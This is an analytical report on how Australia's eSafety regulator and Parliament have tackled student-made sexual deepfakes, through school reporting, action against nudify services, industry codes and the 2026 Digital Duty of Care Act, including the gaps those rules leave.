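In October 2026 eSafety said it had helped roll out a school-based reporting system in response to boys making and sharing sexualised deepfakes of girls, according to coverage of its submission to the federal parliamentary inquiry into AI. Inman Grant was due to give evidence to the inquiry that week, and McConvey (2026) already called her the outgoing Commissioner in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*.

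The Queenslander article does not say where the system operates, who runs it or whether reports go to the school, the police or eSafety. eSafety did not mention the system in its May list of work on deepfakes in schools. The rollout may have come later, or a state education department may have led the project and eSafety played a smaller part.

A system that lets students report to their own school could help those who stay silent because they don't know where to get help. But the school would still decide whether to call police, and Inman Grant said schools were not always doing so.

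## Action against nudify services and the law of 2026

In September 2025, eSafety also began to pursue the companies behind nudify services, using industry codes and standards under the Online Safety Act. It did so because schools and removal notices deal with existing images, while a nudify service that stays online can make thousands more. In November 2026, Parliament gave eSafety more direct powers.

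### The case for holding companies responsible

A week after the Bacchus Marsh images circulated, McKibbin, Isobe and Kuruppu (2024) argued in *Big tech and porn platforms are the real perpetrators behind 'sickening' deepfakes* that regulators should pursue pornography platforms and technology companies. The three University of Melbourne researchers called the images child sexual abuse, but pointed out that the boy accused of making them was also a child. In their view, condemning him and teaching more lessons on consent makes children responsible for online safety and lets the "real perpetrators" off. They also wanted earlier help for young people who worry about their own sexual behaviour.

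Their evidence against pornography platforms is weak. They suggest that algorithms lead users from legal to illegal material, based only on comments from one 17-year-old who had viewed child sexual abuse material. Their argument is stronger for nudify services. eSafety later found two that advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option, and a company that markets such a product can hardly put all the blame on its users. The students are still responsible for their actions, and police can caution a boy while eSafety pursues the company, but a safeguard built into a service affects more people than a caution does.

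### The UK company and Hugging Face

On 8 September 2025, eSafety announced a formal warning to a UK company for breaching an industry standard. eSafety had learned of two of the company's websites through reports from the public. Students had used the sites to make fake nudes of their classmates, and the two sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. A formal warning carries no fine, but eSafety said it could seek civil penalties of up to $49.5 million if the breach continued.

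About eleven weeks later, the company blocked Australians from three services. eSafety did not explain where the third had come from. It gave almost the same traffic figure as before, about 100,000 visits a month, so either the third service had few users or eSafety reused the old number. Visits also differ from visitors, since one person who returns ten times counts as one visitor but ten visits.

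In the same release, eSafety said that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, had changed its terms of service. Australians had downloaded models from platforms like this one and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children. Hugging Face now requires anyone who uploads a model to take steps to prevent such misuse. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can take action if it doesn't.

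That gives eSafety a large company to hold to account, but much still depends on the uploaders, who may be anonymous, and on someone noticing a breach. The new terms also can't disable models that people have already downloaded.

### The Directions to Comply

The Age-Restricted Material Codes, which industry drafted, took effect in March 2026. They require services that let users view or generate pornography to keep out people under 18 by checking or estimating users' ages, known as age assurance. eSafety (2026) first enforced them in May, against a provider based in Argentina that had not answered its earlier approaches. Its Direction to Comply gave the company 14 days. If the company missed the deadline, eSafety could seek penalties or order search engines to stop linking to the site.

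The service and two associated ones soon closed to Australians, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, published in June. Their landing pages were still visible, but the content was blurred and users could not log in. The services said they would stay offline until they had age assurance. In early June eSafety sent a second Direction to another company, which promised to comply within three weeks.

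eSafety then announced that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had "either withdrawn access, or taken measures to comply". The seven were the three UK services, the three that had just closed and the one whose owner had promised to comply. By then, however, the UK services had a new owner and were open to Australians again, with age checks. Only three of the seven were therefore closed, and one had so far only made a promise. By October the count was eight, according to The Queenslander's report of eSafety's submission to the parliamentary inquiry into AI. The report does not identify the eighth.

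eSafety also said that Australians had previously visited the seven services "hundreds of thousands of times a month". The published figures add up to about 150,000, made up of 100,000 for the UK services and 50,000 for the main service that closed in June. The others would need at least 50,000 between them to justify the plural. These figures also come from different months, and some of the same people may have used one service after losing access to another.

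### What the two sets of rules can stop

eSafety used a different legal basis in each round. The formal warning relied on an industry standard that took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. It requires safeguards against making child sexual exploitation material. eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) lists, among the high-impact services it covers, nudify apps "without effective controls to prevent their application to children". This wording suggests that an app could reliably refuse photos of children, go on making fake nudes of adults and still meet the standard.

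The Directions to Comply relied on the age-restricted codes, which concern the user's age. Under eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), a generative AI service whose sole or main purpose is to make pornography is automatically Tier 1, the highest risk level. A nudify service therefore can't avoid the rules by assessing itself as low-risk.

Neither set of rules covers every case that could arise in a school, even if the safeguards work perfectly:

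| Who uses the service, and whose photo | Industry standard | Age-restricted codes |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old, with a photo of a classmate aged 15 | Should stop it | Should stop it |
| An 18-year-old student, with a photo of a classmate aged 16 | Should stop it | No effect |
| A 16-year-old, with a photo of an adult teacher | No effect | Should stop it |
| An adult, with a photo of an adult teacher | No effect | No effect |

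The safeguards won't work perfectly. Software can't reliably tell from a photo whether a girl is 17 or 18, and a boy may get past an age check with an older brother's account. Neither set of rules can stop someone from running a downloaded model on his own computer.

### "A tangible impact"

When the UK company withdrew, Inman Grant said eSafety believed this would have "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who fell victim. eSafety has not published a count of these victims that could be used to check this. The closest available figures are for reports of altered intimate images across all ages. These reports averaged about nine a month in the second half of 2025 and 15 a month from January to March 2026, just after the withdrawal.

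The figures don't support the prediction, but they don't show that the withdrawal failed either. Victims may report images long after someone made them, and reports might have risen even faster if the UK services had stayed open.

Some users probably moved to other services. In May eSafety said Australian traffic to the Argentina-based provider's service had risen sharply over six months, a period that includes the UK withdrawal, and had reached nearly 40,000 visits a month by March. eSafety gave no starting figure and did not suggest a cause. Even if former users of the UK services made all of those visits, they would replace less than half the traffic those services lost. Total use may therefore have fallen, unless people also moved to sites eSafety hasn't mentioned.

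The return of the UK services also weakens the prediction, which assumed they would stay closed. Their age checks should keep out many students, and the industry standard still requires the services to prevent images of children. eSafety said the services had "additional safety measures" but named only age assurance. It has published no tests of these measures and no figures on how many Australians get around age checks or location blocks.

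In June, Inman Grant made the more modest and more plausible claim that age assurance was "by no means a silver bullet" and that regulators needed to keep "adding friction". The UK services were free to use, and a boy acting on impulse may give up if he has to prove his age or look for another site, though a determined one probably won't.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The government announced in September 2025 that it would ban nudify services. Communications Minister Anika Wells said the ban would not eliminate the problem "in one fell swoop", according to SBS. At a press conference, a journalist suggested that eSafety already had some of these powers and that they did not seem to be working. Wells replied that the plan was "about going further", according to a transcript published by the Department of Infrastructure.

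Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 on 25 November, after a deal between the government and the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Part of it was in effect by early December. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported that eSafety could now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. Platforms that ignore removal notices also face higher penalties.

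The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released on 8 September, shows how the government meant the notices to work. The House of Representatives later amended the bill, so details of the Act may differ. Under the draft, if eSafety has reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website meets the "predominant" test, it can order an app store or search engine to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it within 24 hours. The app store or search engine can appeal to a tribunal. The maximum penalty for ignoring the order is 6,000 penalty units, or roughly $10 million for a company. eSafety would have to report each year how many of these notices it gives.

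This fills the gap in the last row of the table, because the ages of the user and the person in the photo no longer matter. eSafety also doesn't need an answer from a company in Argentina if it can give orders to the app stores and search engines that Australians use to find the service. In June, eSafety was still only examining whether these companies met their obligations under the codes.

A website stays online after a link to it is removed, and students can still send each other the address. A blocking notice could deal with this. The September draft had no separate blocking power for fake nudes, so either the government added one later or Telecompaper was using "blocking" loosely to mean removing links and access.

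The "predominant" test leaves a bigger gap because it doesn't cover a general image generator that makes fake nudes among many other things. A nudify company could also relabel its product as a photo editor, although eSafety could still act if it showed that people mostly used the product to make nudes.

The draft also lets eSafety order search engines to stop linking to an intimate image, but only after it has issued a removal notice for that image. eSafety has mostly relied on informal requests, so it would have to use formal notices more often to benefit from this power.

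The duty of care starts about a year after the Act passed and replaces the existing codes, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). It requires online services to protect users from seriously harmful material, so it could apply to the general image generators that the new notices do not cover. The bill lists deepfake nudes as such material, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer from a site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank. The September draft did not explicitly list fake nudes of adults.

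Until the duty starts, eSafety can keep using the codes and the industry standard. After that, it will have to pursue nudify companies under the duty or with the new notices. The draft would make this easier by letting eSafety staff test services under fictitious identities, for example to see whether an age check works.

Companies that breach the duty face fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. Fines on that scale are a serious threat to a large platform but may not be to a nudify company. Unless the Act also sets a fixed amount, a company with annual revenue of $20 million would risk a fine of at most $1 million, far less than the $49.5 million maximum under the codes.

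### Objections to the Act

Most of the opposition concerned the general duty of care. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* said that the September draft threatened lawful speech and journalism and gave the Communications Minister too much power. After a public backlash, the government dropped the minister's proposed power to add new kinds of harmful material by regulation, according to The Point. It also added a list of material that platforms need not suppress, including journalism and academic research.

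In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for a US technology think tank, objected that the bill's definitions were too broad and that its enforcement powers threatened encryption. They also argued that letting individuals sue platforms would lead to frivolous lawsuits. The encryption objection matters for schools because students share fake nudes in private chats. A messaging service that can't read its users' messages can't check them for these images, but weakening encryption would affect everyone who uses the service.

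The two authors said they preferred rules aimed at demonstrable harms. The notices against nudify services are closer to such rules than the general duty is. The industry association DIGI welcomed action against these apps in 2025.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers many of the same disputes, including the definitions of harm, the burden on businesses and the privacy risks of age assurance. So reported that Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. Critics questioned a clause on hostile attitudes to women. Wells replied that the clause was meant to protect children from content promoting hatred and violence, not to stop people from disagreeing with feminism.

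### Face swaps and other non-sexual fakes

Many of the fakes of school staff reported in early 2026 were non-sexual, such as face swaps. In its October submission, eSafety said that if such a fake falls below the threshold of its complaint schemes, the regulator "may be unable to seek its removal", even if the fake causes deep distress.

The Online Safety Act sets a higher threshold for adults than for children. Material about a student meets the threshold if someone probably meant it to affect her and it would be likely to seriously humiliate, harass, intimidate or threaten her. Material about a teacher meets it only if someone probably intended to cause serious harm and a reasonable person in the teacher's position would find the material menacing, harassing or offensive. A video of a principal's face on a dancer's body might not meet the adult threshold, even if it humiliated him in front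 of the whole school.

The 2026 Act does not appear to change this. For cyberbullying and adult cyber abuse, the Department of Infrastructure's draft gives platforms 24 hours instead of 48 to act on a complaint before eSafety can issue a removal notice. eSafety could also issue a notice without a prior complaint to the platform if making one would risk further harm, or if someone reposts material that was the subject of a notice in the past six months. These changes would help a teacher whose case already meets the threshold, but the draft does not change the threshold. The new notices against nudify services don't help either, because they apply only to tools for making fake nudes.

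The duty of care may protect students more than teachers. The draft requires services to protect children from "abuse, harassment or bullying", but its closest protection for adults covers only material intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing a person.

Two separate bills would go further. Senator Fatima Payman's *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026*, introduced in March 2026, would lower the threshold for adult cyber abuse (Parliament of Australia, 2026). It was still before the Senate in May. The *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*, from November 2025, would give platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove a deepfake made without consent (Digital Policy Alert). If a platform failed to do so, eSafety could order removal within 24 hours. A rule based on consent would help the principal in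 the dance video much more, because he would not have to show that anyone meant to cause him serious harm. It could also cover political satire unless Parliament made an exception.
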